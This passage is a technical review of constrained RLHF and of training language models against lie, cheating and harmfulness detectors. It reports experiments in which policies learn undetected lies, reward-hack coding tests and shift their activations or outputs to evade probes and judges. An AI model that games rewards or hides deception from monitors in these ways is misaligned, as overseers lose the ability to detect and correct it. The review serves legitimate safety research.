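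The problem arises only when violations earn more reward than compliant outputs. With the same $\beta$ and violations that earn 1 point less, accepted violations fall to about 2 in 100,000 outputs. Even without the constraint, all violations together fall below 0.04 per cent. If violations and compliant outputs earn the same reward, accepted violations stay at about 0.1 per cent. A developer therefore needs to know how the task reward scores the harmful outputs that the classifier accepts, and the classifier's catch rate on the base policy doesn't show this.

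### Does the limit hold during training?

Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF tries to keep the average score from its cost model within a limit $b$ by adjusting the price of harm after each round:

$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat C-b)\},$$

where $\hat C$ is the average learned cost of the latest outputs and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\eta=0.1$ and an average cost 2 points over the limit, $\lambda$ rises by 0.2 in a round. It goes on rising until the cost is back within the limit, by which time it may be higher than necessary. The policy then becomes too cautious, $\lambda$ falls, and the cost can climb over the limit again.

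Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, say methods of this kind are prone to violations and oscillation in practice. Their experiments use simulated robots with a known cost, so they involve no classifier error. Their alternative gives the policy a small bonus for staying within the limit. The bonus levels off well inside the limit and turns smoothly into a penalty outside it. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, note that the theory behind a changing $\lambda$ guarantees that the constraint is met only on average over the rounds of training. A developer releases a single model, which may come from a round that exceeded the limit.

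Pandit and colleagues keep $\lambda$ fixed and apply the penalty only to the excess. If $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ the average learned cost, the policy maximises

$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\max\{J_C(\pi)-b,\ 0\}.$$

A short argument shows what this guarantees. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises this expression and $\pi^*$ the best policy within the limit. Since $\pi^*$ pays no penalty,

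$$J_R(\hat\pi)-\lambda\times\text{excess}\ \ge\ J_R(\pi^*),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{excess}\ \le\ \frac{J_R(\hat\pi)-J_R(\pi^*)}{\lambda}.$$

If every reward lies between $-R$ and $R$, the excess is at most $2R/\lambda$. The paper's theorem gives $R/\lambda$, but that requires rewards to span a range of only $R$, such as 0 to $R$. With $R=10$, a $\lambda$ of 1,000 keeps the average at most 0.02 above the limit. A $\lambda$ of 20 allows an excess of 1, which doesn't restrict the average at all, because the cost model's scores lie between 0 and 1.

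Pandit and colleagues use a moderate $\lambda$ without calculating it from $R$, and report tests in which this kept safety high. The theorem also describes the exact best policy, which training a neural network may not find. Pandit and colleagues say their method enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", so the "certifiable" guarantee is about the average learned cost and doesn't rule out individual harmful replies.

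### Does it still hold on new inputs?

Research on fair classification shows that a constraint can fail on new data even when no learned classifier defines it. Suppose a bank trains a classifier to approve loans and requires that the approval rates of two groups differ by at most 5 percentage points. The most accurate classifier within the limit will often have a gap of exactly 5 points on the training data, because narrowing the gap further would reduce accuracy. On new applicants, chance variation will put the gap above 5 points about half the time. With 200 people in each group and approval rates near 50 per cent, the standard error of the gap is 5 points, so a true gap of 10 would not be surprising.

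Selection makes this worse, because training compares many possible classifiers and some meet the limit only by chance on the people in the data. This is the optimiser's curse applied to a constraint. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) addressed it in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*. One part of their algorithm fits the classifier to the training set, and another enforces the constraints on a separate validation set. They found, in theory and in experiments, that constraints then held considerably better on new data.

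For language models, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) also hold back some data in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, belongs to the *Seldonian* family of algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019. The user of a Seldonian algorithm defines unsafe behaviour and chooses a probability $\delta$. The probability that the algorithm returns an unsafe solution must then be at most $\delta$, and the algorithm may return no solution at all.

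HC-RLHF divides the prompts into two sets. It trains a candidate model on one set, much as Safe RLHF does but with a stricter limit, so that the candidate is more likely to pass the test that follows. The candidate then answers the $m$ prompts in the other set, and the cost model scores the replies. From these scores the algorithm calculates an upper bound on the average cost:

$$\text{upper bound}=\text{sample average}+t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt m}.$$

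Here $t_{1-\delta}$ comes from Student's t distribution and is about 1.28 for $\delta=0.1$ and a large $m$. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the base model.

For example, suppose the limit is 0, the sample average is −0.10 and the standard deviation is 3. With 4,000 test prompts the bound is about −0.04, and the model passes. With 400 prompts and the same average, the bound is about +0.09, and the model fails.

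The guarantee covers only the average score from one fixed cost model, on prompts from the same distribution as the test set. It assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples. Chittepu and colleagues describe an alternative for bounded costs that doesn't need this assumption. They warn that the guarantee can weaken if users change how they phrase their requests or if harmful prompts that were rare in the data become common.

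The theorem bounds how often the whole procedure returns a model over the limit, but it does not guarantee that 90 per cent of the returned models are within it. If every candidate were slightly over the limit, up to 10 per cent could still pass by luck, and every returned model would then be unsafe.

Chittepu and colleagues ran the full procedure 30 times with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and $\delta=0.1$. All 30 candidates passed, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. A failure rate of almost 10 per cent could still produce 30 runs without a failure. In a single comparison at five limits, HC-RLHF met all five on held-out data, while Safe RLHF met the three loosest and missed the two strictest. Safe RLHF may have missed those two limits in training as well, so this doesn't prove that its constraint failed to carry over to new prompts. All these tests measured safety with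 the same cost model that guided the training.

### What does a cost of zero mean?

A limit on average cost is only as meaningful as the cost model's scale. Safe RLHF's cost model learns from comparisons of which reply is more harmful and from judgements of whether each reply is safe. Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can outweigh the judgements. For $k$ replies to a prompt there are $k$ judgements but $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons, so five replies give 5 judgements and 10 comparisons. Even if all five are harmless, the comparisons push up the cost of the least harmless one, and in a constructed example its cost ends up on the unsafe side of zero.

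Pandit and colleagues also report that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to individual words. When a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, the reply said that it wasn't realistic without tools and suggested calling a locksmith. The cost model wrongly scored this reply as unsafe, and the researchers say the same weakness can let harmful replies through. They trained their own cost model on safe-or-unsafe labels alone, and it agreed with human judgements about 92 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't show how many of the disagreements were harmful replies scored as safe, or whether a policy could learn to produce such replies.

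HC-RLHF instead trains its cost model on comparisons alone. The training loss depends only on the difference between two replies' costs, so adding 5 to every cost would leave the loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't make zero the boundary between harmless and harmful. The main tests nevertheless use zero as the limit, so the statistical guarantee applies to a threshold that the labels didn't determine.

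Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, give zero a clear meaning and prove a theorem about the true cost. They assume that each reply has a true cost $c^*$, and that the probability of a labeller calling it unsafe is

$$P(\text{unsafe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c^*}}.$$

A true cost of zero therefore means that half of labellers would call the reply unsafe. If 12 out of 100 labellers call it unsafe, its estimated cost is $\log(0.12/0.88)\approx-2$. In each round, people label a sample of the *current* policy's replies, and their algorithm uses these labels to estimate the average true cost and adjust $\lambda$.

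Fresh labels reveal the violations that the classifier misses in the worked example. With a very large $\lambda$, the classifier flags none of the final policy's outputs, but people who labelled 1,000 of them would find about 53 violations. Raising $\lambda$ has no effect on these violations if the learned cost still scores them as harmless, so the theorem of Du and colleagues also depends on how well the preference data cover the policy's replies. With good coverage, enough labels and enough rounds, the amount by which the average true cost exceeds the limit shrinks towards zero with high probability. A second version of the algorithm collects preferences on unfamiliar replies during training, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the original data's coverage.

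This claim is much stronger than a bound on learned cost, but it relies on the assumed formula for how people label replies, and it is still about an average. A reply that 98 per cent of labellers call unsafe has a true cost of about 3.9, and one that 2 per cent call unsafe has a true cost of about −3.9. A policy that produced both kinds equally often would meet an average limit of zero exactly.

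Their experiments also leave out human labels on the current policy's replies, the theorem's most valuable ingredient, because collecting them during training is expensive. One version uses a fixed $\lambda$, and the other adjusts it with a public cost model from the Safe RLHF project. The main results come from another cost model from the same project.

### What independent judges found

Safe RLHF (Dai et al.) provides the clearest count of true violations for this family of methods. Crowdworkers judged replies from the starting model and from the model after three rounds of training, and the share of harmful replies fell from about 53 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. This is strong evidence that a learned constraint can greatly reduce real harm. But because the team collected new labels between rounds, the result doesn't show what would happen with long training against one fixed cost model.

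Later papers mostly report comparisons between models. These don't measure how often either model does harm, because a model can win even when both models' replies are harmful or both are harmless. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's reply more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 46 per cent of cases and less harmless in 29 per cent. If the two were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Human evaluators preferred Pandit and colleagues' model in about 60 per cent of comparisons, for both harmlessness and helpfulness, on ordinary prompts and on prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

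Chittepu and colleagues' best-of-n experiment, which chose among replies using different values of $\lambda$, gives a reason for caution about learned costs. On held-out prompts, the average cost assigned by their model crossed the limit at almost exactly the $\lambda$ they had calculated, so the constraint, as measured by that model, carried over well. A public cost model from the Safe RLHF project also rated the replies as much more harmful without a penalty than with one. But GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings of the same replies, on a scale from 1 to 10, hardly changed with $\lambda$.

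Chittepu and colleagues think the flat ratings for best-of-n come from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which seemed to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of overall quality. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the public reward and cost models. This may be part of the explanation, but the same judge gave higher harmlessness ratings as $\lambda$ rose for three other methods, which steer a model word by word instead of choosing among finished replies. It could evidently detect some improvements in harmlessness. The flat ratings are therefore also compatible with the penalty having lowered the learned cost without making the replies much safer. Human labels on a few hundred replies would help considerably in distinguishing these explanations.

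The experiments with HC-RLHF, Du and colleagues' algorithm and best-of-n use cost models to measure constraint satisfaction, and none of them counts how often the resulting model's replies broke the rule by human standards.

### The earlier experience with toxic language

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested several ways to make language models less toxic and evaluated them with both an automatic toxicity classifier and human raters. Basic interventions greatly improved the automatic scores. After strong interventions, however, the raters often disagreed with the classifier about the outputs it still scored as highly toxic.

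This disagreement is in the opposite direction to the one in the worked example, and simple arithmetic can explain it. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's outputs are toxic, and the classifier flags 90 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. About 83 per cent of flagged outputs are then toxic. If an intervention removes 99 per cent of the toxic outputs and the classifier's error rates stay the same, only about 4 per cent of flagged outputs are toxic. Nearly everything the classifier still flags is harmless, so pushing its score down further mostly removes harmless text.

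Those wrongful rejections were spread unevenly. Welbl and colleagues found that the interventions made the models worse at handling text about marginalised groups or in their dialects. A developer who looked only at the average toxicity score would have missed this.

The study is consistent with the worked example. A filter that removes toxic text has no competing task reward that favours toxic outputs, so it is unlikely to increase the share of accepted violations by more than the small amount that comes from discarding other outputs. Disagreement about high-scoring outputs is also weak evidence about toxic outputs with low scores, which an optimised policy could exploit.

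### Constraints that a robot has to learn

Simulated robots make the true constraint easy to measure, because an experimenter can hide the real rule during training and use it only to score the result. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, did this with four mazes. An expert had steered around forbidden areas, and the learner had to work out from the expert's routes where those areas were. A planner then found the shortest path through the parts of the learned map marked as safe. The table shows how often the robot was in a forbidden area, as a percentage of time steps:

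| Maze | True map | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 17.4% | 4.2% |
| Wide | 3.2% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| Disk | 0.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 20.9% | 9.3% |

The planned routes never enter an area that the learned map marks as unsafe. The robot sometimes cuts a corner even with the true map, which accounts for the violations in the first column. Most of the additional violations must come from forbidden areas that the learned map wrongly marks as safe.

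These violations also raised the robot's task reward, which was higher with the earlier method's map than with the true one in all four mazes. In the Obstacle maze, for instance, it averaged −45.8 with the earlier method's map and −58.2 with the true map. A planner that searches for the shortest route will use any gap that the map wrongly shows in a forbidden area, because routes through such gaps are shorter than the permitted ones.

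The new method searches for these places deliberately. Zhang and colleagues first learn a model of how the robot moves, then use it to simulate small changes to the expert's actions and check whether the changed route earns more reward. If the expert was already earning as much as the rules allowed, any route that earns more must break a rule, so the method trains the constraint to mark such routes as unsafe. This reasoning is exact only if the expert is optimal and the simulation is perfect, and neither is true in practice. Even so, the method puts the examples of violations where a policy trained to maximise reward is most likely to go. It needs no recordings of real violations, whereas the earlier method also learned from recordings that could include unsafe behaviour.

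The results were similar in five harder tasks with simulated walking robots. The researchers trained policies only on recorded steps that the learned constraint classed as safe, so all the training data satisfied it. In one task, a four-legged robot still broke the true rule in about 82 of every 1,000 steps with the earlier method's constraint, compared with about 15 with the new one. Across the five tasks, the new constraint reduced average violations by between 35 and 97 per cent, although violations varied a great deal from run to run.

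A policy can also break a rule that none of its training data break. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an operator who stops a robot just before it hits an obstacle. None of the recorded states is a collision, but in the last few the robot is moving too fast to avoid one without help. The data give a learner no evidence that these last states are dangerous.

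Xue and colleagues removed all the unsafe data from 17 simulated tasks and trained six existing methods on the rest. The best method was safe on 3 tasks, and two were safe on none. The researchers then gave three of the methods a cost function that a language model wrote from a description of the rule. They told the language model to draw the boundary wider than the rule required, and checked the function against up to 100 examples of real violations. They also simulated what would happen after each recorded state, so that the methods could learn which safe states led to violations.

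With these additions, the three methods were safe on 8, 12 and 15 tasks, up from 2, 1 and 0. But the safest method's average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale where 1 is the best return in the original data. The written cost function isn't a trained classifier, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about learned constraints. A method also counted as safe on a task if its average cost per attempt was at most 10, although the constraint required a cost of zero.

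## Does training against a detector of deception or cheating remove the behaviour?

Researchers who have trained models against detectors of lying or cheating report both honest models and models that lie undetected. Many of these detectors use a model's internal activations as well as, or instead of, its words. Developers hope this makes the detectors hard to evade, because activations may differ between true and false statements even when the text shows no sign of lying. But training can change a model's outputs so that the detector misclassifies them, or change its activations so that the same output gets a different score. Because of this risk, some people think developers should never train on these detectors.

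### Lie detectors that help to label replies

Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave ran the most detailed experiment with lie detectors in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They used language models to write about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, and a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one example, an app's records show it recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks if anything unusual has happened, and one reply admits the problem while the other denies it. A reply counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it.

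Cundy and Gleave trained a probe on 5 per cent of the examples, using activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They used it to help label the rest, sending only the replies it flagged to the expensive labellers. The probe caught about 68 per cent of lies when it flagged 0.1 per cent of honest replies, and 91 per cent when it flagged 1 per cent. To catch more than 99 per cent of lies, it had to flag over 10 per cent of honest replies.

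They then trained policies on these labels by two methods. With GRPO, which is *on-policy*, the policy writes new replies during training, and a reward model learned from the labels scores them. The policy can therefore discover lies that score well. DPO is *off-policy*, which means that it learns only from the existing pairs and gets no feedback on new replies. GPT-4o, which agreed with human judgements 91 per cent of the time, counted the lies in the trained models' replies to new prompts. Three of the policies had these results:

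| Method | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the change from honesty to lying was abrupt, occurring at a sensitivity of about 70 or 75 per cent according to the main text and nearer 60 according to an appendix. Below that point, more than 85 per cent of replies were lies, and nearly all of these passed the probe used in labelling. With DPO, lying increased gradually as sensitivity fell, but stayed under 25 per cent at realistic sensitivities. The original Llama model already lied in 22 per cent of its replies to these prompts, so DPO did not make it much worse at those sensitivities.

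The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a sensitivity of about 70 per cent and a penalty weight $\beta$ below 0.05, GRPO produced undetected lies about 90 per cent of the time, but the lying rate fell towards zero as the weight increased. At a sensitivity of about 90 per cent, the weight made much less difference. The weight made no significant difference with DPO, where lying stayed below 10 per cent even under very weak penalties.

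### Undetected lying was still the best policy

With the labelling values given earlier (2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth, −1 for a detected lie), a policy that lies without adapting to a probe that catches a share $T$ of lies averages

$$-T+2(1-T)=2-3T.$$

This is less than the 1 point for honesty whenever $T$ is above one third. At a sensitivity of 57 per cent, such a policy would average 0.29 points, yet the GRPO policy trained at that sensitivity lied 93 per cent of the time. Lies caught at that rate score less on average than honesty, so the policy must have learned to produce the lies that the probe misses, each of which is worth 2 points.

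Undetected lies are worth 2 points at every sensitivity below 100 per cent, so the honest policies were not optimal. The KL penalty doesn't change this at the default $\beta$ of 0.1, because a one-point advantage still multiplies the odds of an undetected lie by about 22,000. The policies must therefore have stayed honest because training didn't find these higher-reward lies, or because the reward model hadn't learned to recognise them.

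Cundy and Gleave found evidence for the second explanation, that when a probe is very sensitive, undetected lies are so rare in the labelled data that a reward model has few examples to learn from. They trained another reward model on the exact point values, which made it better at separating undetected lies from detected ones. At a probe sensitivity of 88 per cent, it recognised about 35 per cent of undetected lies, and policies trained with it lied about 25 per cent of the time. At a sensitivity of 70 per cent, it recognised about 55 per cent, and the policies lied about 90 per cent of the time. The policies stayed mostly honest only above a sensitivity of about 75 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent with the ordinary reward model. Cundy and Gleave doubt that better recognition alone explains so large an increase in lying.

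A better reward model thus made lying more likely, which is worrying if this method is to be used on stronger models. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn which lies escape detection, but probes also improve with model size. Policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size. The experiment is also simplified. Its labellers follow a fixed formula, and its only dataset measures truthfulness but not how useful a reply is.

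Cundy and Gleave also tried a cheaper scheme that gives every flagged reply −1 without sending it to an expensive labeller. With 60,000 lies, a sensitivity of 80 per cent and 1 per cent of honest replies flagged, this saves about 48,600 expensive labels. Results were similar up to a sensitivity of about 90 per cent, but above that lying became more common again. The probe then wrongly rejects many honest replies, and they suggest that the reward model learns about the probe from these mistakes too. These results are preliminary, and the rise at a sensitivity of 95 per cent may reflect a single policy.

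### A coding task where cheating arises by itself

In the lie-detector study, the labels reward undetected lying directly. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) instead wanted deception to arise as a side effect of an ordinary reward. They gave models programming problems with a visible test and rewarded them for passing it. A model could write a real solution or a program that just returned the answer the test expected. The researchers used hidden tests to tell which it had done.

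The researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward when a probe classified the output as deceptive. They trained the probe on chat examples, none of which involved cheating at code, because a developer may not know in advance how a model will cheat. Even so, the probe was good at distinguishing honest programs from cheating ones before the models were trained with this penalty. The models included Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3-70B.

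A deceptive output can pass the probe because the text is misleading or because training has changed the model's activations. To tell these cases apart, the researchers had the original model read the trained model's output and applied the probe to the original model's activations. This gives four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Deceptive output? | Probe on the trained model | Probe on the original model |
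|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | No | Passes it | Passes it |
| Blatant deception | Yes | Flags it | Flags it |
| Obfuscated activations | Yes | Passes it | Flags it |
| Obfuscated policy | Yes | Passes it | Passes it |

All four outcomes occurred. Obfuscated activations appeared with or without a penalty, because ordinary reinforcement learning changed the activations enough to make the probe unreliable. Obfuscated policies appeared when the researchers used the penalty. Raising both the penalty and the KL weight led to more honest policies, and Taufeeque and colleagues report reliably getting honest policies with a KL weight of 0.1. When both were high enough, the models performed about as well as models trained without the incentive to cheat.

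This is encouraging, because the honest models learned the task despite a reward that favoured cheating. But it doesn't mean every strong penalty works. According to one abstract of the study, sufficiently high settings "reliably yield honest policies", but according to the one on the researchers' own site, they "can yield honest policies". The weaker wording is safer for a developer with a different task, who would have to find out how high the settings need to be for that task.

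Taufeeque and colleagues also argue mathematically that a penalty in reinforcement learning encourages only obfuscated policies. The reason is in the gradient. Let $c_\theta(y)$ be the probe's score for output $y$, read from a policy with parameters $\theta$. The full gradient of the average score is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[c_\theta(y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[c_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta c_\theta(y)\big].$$

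The first term changes how often the policy produces each output, and the second changes how the model represents a given output. Policy gradient methods use only the first term because they treat the penalty as a fixed number, so they don't directly train the model to hide a lie in its activations. Methods that send gradients through the probe use both terms.

### How good does the detector have to be?

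Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, also studied cheating on coding problems, but their penalties mostly failed. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ten times for each setting. A correct program earned 3 points, plus 0.5 if the code compiled, and a loophole let the model earn the 3 points without solving the problem. Without a detector, the model ended up cheating in all ten runs on the standard problems.

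The researchers first tried penalties from a probe trained on other kinds of data and from a large language model acting as a judge. Most runs still ended in cheating. They also simulated detectors by reversing the true answer at random. Simulated detectors that were right only 70 or 90 per cent of the time did at least as well as the real ones, even though the real ones had been at least as accurate before training.

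Suppose a successful cheat earns $R$ points, the model solves a share $p$ of problems honestly, and each flagged output loses $\lambda$ points. The detector catches a share $T$ of cheats and wrongly flags a share $F$ of honest attempts. Cheating then averages $R-\lambda T$ and honest attempts average $pR-\lambda F$, so honesty pays better when

$$\lambda\,(T-F)>R\,(1-p).$$

The difference $T-F$ is Youden's index again. In an example from Wong and colleagues, the detector is 90 per cent accurate, the model solves 35 per cent of problems, and the penalty equals the 3-point reward. Including the half point for code that compiles, cheating earns an average of 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25. At the same accuracy, cheating would earn more than honest attempts if the model solved fewer than 20 per cent of problems.

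As with the faulty verifiers, random errors leave $T$ and $F$ fixed, but a policy can lower a real detector's $T$ by producing cheats that pass. The judge's accuracy dropped by 43 per cent during training in three runs. Three other judges not used in training were also 30 to 34 per cent less accurate on the same policies. Passing a held-out detector is therefore weaker evidence of honesty if that detector shares the first one's blind spots. More capable judges kept more of their accuracy during training, although all the judges had scored about the same on a fixed test set beforehand.

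Wong and colleagues disagree with Taufeeque and colleagues about activations, concluding that an ordinary probe penalty is enough to encourage them to shift. In every run with the penalty, cheating first spread through text that the probe misjudged, and the activations shifted later. The gradient formula doesn't rule out this conclusion, because rewarding some outputs over others changes the same weights that produce the activations. When Wong and colleagues used the probe without a penalty, the model still cheated in some runs, but its activations didn't shift in the probe's favour. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the shift in their setting. However, the two teams used different probes and models, and the correlation between penalty strength and the size of the shift was only 0.24.

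Training the probe on the cheating itself helped a lot. Wong and colleagues collected outputs from three unmonitored runs, trained a probe on them and repeated those runs with a penalty. None ended in cheating, and the activations didn't shift. In seven runs with new random seeds, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the activations shifted about as much as with the original probe. A developer who looked only at behaviour in those seven runs would not have noticed that the probe was becoming less reliable.

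### Penalising flagged outputs or screening them out

A developer can discard flagged outputs before they affect training, which is called *screening*, instead of penalising them. A penalty trains the policy to avoid whatever the detector flags, which it could do by stopping cheating or by cheating in ways the detector misses. Screening gives the policy much less information about the detector, but any cheating the detector misses still receives its full reward.

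Wong and colleagues compared screening with a fixed penalty for flagged outputs and a penalty proportional to the detector's score. Screening completely prevented the shift in activations when the detector was a probe, although in some runs the model still cheated by producing text that the probe misclassified. Screening gave no benefit when the detector was a judge.

Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better. Runs in which more of the early reward came from the detector tended to have less cheating (correlation −0.65). Weak or infrequent penalties failed even without the model evading the detector, because cheating still increased total reward when the detector caught some of it. But when the researchers doubled the weight of a proportional penalty, 40 per cent of runs broke down and produced almost no correct answers. A developer therefore needs a penalty strong enough that cheating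 no longer increases total reward, but not so strong that avoiding the penalty becomes the main task.

The researchers then combined several changes, including a lower threshold for flagging, easier problems, screening for probes and a more capable judge model. They tried these on two other tasks. In one, a medical chatbot earned half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Compared with unmonitored training, the changes cut this behaviour by 22.4 percentage points with a probe and 23.2 with a judge. Both results matched those of a model trained without the faulty reward.

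In the other task, the model wrote short biographies and could increase its reward by adding invented facts. The improved judge cut this behaviour by 86.2 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68 per cent of such cases in its training data but only about 30 per cent of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. Screening and easier problems made the probe's results slightly worse here, so screening doesn't reliably help, even with probes.

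### Frozen probes and updated probes

A developer can also send gradients through the probe, which provides direct information about how to change the model's activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this with harmful and dishonest replies. The experiments started with two models that readily answered harmful requests: Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. At each step, the model wrote replies, the probe scored the activations, and training updated the model to lower the score. A KL penalty limited how much the model changed on ordinary instructions.

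For a probe score $z$, where positive means harmful, the loss for each token was

$$\max(0,\ 1+z).$$

The loss reaches zero once $z$ is at or below −1, so the probe has to classify the activations as harmless with some margin. With a frozen probe, the loss fell to zero, but the average harmfulness of replies to 100 test prompts stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

When the researchers updated the probe after every step, harmfulness fell substantially. This needed no new labels, because they ran the changed model on the same 1,500 labelled texts and adjusted the probe to the new activations. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, which describes a very similar experiment, reports that training a new probe from scratch at each step also worked.

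This method resembles VICE, the robot method, but VICE adds the policy's new behaviour to the classifier's data, while the probe is updated on the same texts each time. The probe can follow changes in how the model represents those texts, but it gets no labelled examples of new kinds of harmful reply that the model learns to write.

The less harmful replies also weren't always sensible. At most 1 per cent of the selected models' replies to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. Some replies turned the request into a harmless one, but a large share, especially from Mistral, were broken text. Nonsense is a safer response to a dangerous request than an answer, but developers will usually want a clear refusal.

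The honesty results were better. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against dishonesty probes and measured how often it contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure, on 100 prompts from the MASK test. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes that all had to pass a reply. The replies stayed coherent, and the model kept its general abilities. Choosing the best version of each model on the same 100 prompts inflated the scores somewhat, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of 0.28.

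They then trained new linear probes on the finished models to see if harmfulness and dishonesty were still detectable. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new probes reached 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values for the original models, so training had not erased the distinction. But these figures come from held-out texts like those in the probe's training data, so they don't directly measure how well a new probe would catch the finished model's own harmful replies.

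### Toxicity and held-out probes

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used held-out probes to check whether training had made toxicity harder to detect. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, to respond less offensively to offensive comments. The original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. They then trained the model with DPO, using the reply with the lowest probe score as the preferred one and the reply with the highest score as the rejected one. They also tried averaging ten probes and, for comparison, ranking replies with an ordinary text classifier.

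After training, the researchers tested two probes that had not been used during training and two new ones trained on the finished model. The original model's toxicity rate was 23 per cent.

| What ranked the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

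Training against probes reduced toxicity, and toxicity was easier to detect afterwards than it was after training against the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that this is because DPO rewards the model for keeping the features that distinguish preferred from rejected replies. Toxicity may also have stayed easier to detect because DPO trains on fixed pairs of replies, so the model never gets a reward for a new reply that happens to fool the probe.

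The evidence is weak, though. Each result comes from a single training run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the model trained with the text classifier and the model trained with one of the probes differ by three replies. The text classifier also measured the final toxicity, which favours the model trained on its scores.

Another experiment sent gradients through a frozen probe while the model learned to imitate toxic comments. Ordinary training raised toxicity from 22 to 38 per cent, and training with the probe penalty raised it to 35. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, but newly trained ones still had an AUC of at least 0.957. As in the harmfulness experiments, a frozen probe did little to change the behaviour, although the model's activations still contained the information needed to detect it.

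### Rewards read from a frozen copy of the model

A developer can apply the probe to a separate, frozen model so that the policy cannot shift the activations the probe reads. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) did this with Gemma-3-12B to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. One pair of probes found factual claims in the policy's answers and estimated which were false. The policy then had to maintain, retract or correct each suspect claim, and another pair of probes supplied a reward for good retractions and corrections.

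The reward probes read the original model's activations as it processed the policy's text. The policy could still learn to write text that the probes misclassified, but changes in its own activations couldn't affect its reward. The researchers also required replies to be readable and on topic, and trained the policy for 360 steps.

The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 35 came from inserting them as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The 58 per cent figure also depends on generating 32 possible corrections and using the probes to choose among them. Without this training, the original model made about 31 per cent fewer errors when the researchers added the monitoring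 probes and inserted its corrections.

The trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 on average, compared with 63.6), so saying less doesn't explain the improvement. The reward probes also worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to evade them. Prasad and colleagues say that more optimisation might change this. They also used Gemini 2.5 Pro both to label the probes' training data and to measure the final results. A policy that had learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes would therefore look better than it was, although the researchers checked Gemini's judgements by hand. Rewards from the probes cost about a ninetieth as much as rewards from Gemini would have.

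### When does the behaviour go away?

The most important difference between these experiments is what the rest of the training rewards. In the toxicity, harmfulness and hallucination experiments, the main training signal didn't reward misbehaviour, except when the model was trained to imitate toxic comments, and there the probe barely helped. In the lie-detector and coding experiments, an undetected lie or cheat earned a higher reward than honest work, and the results ranged from almost complete honesty to almost complete deception. The favourable results with updated probes and frozen copies therefore don't show that these methods would work against a strong incentive to deceive.

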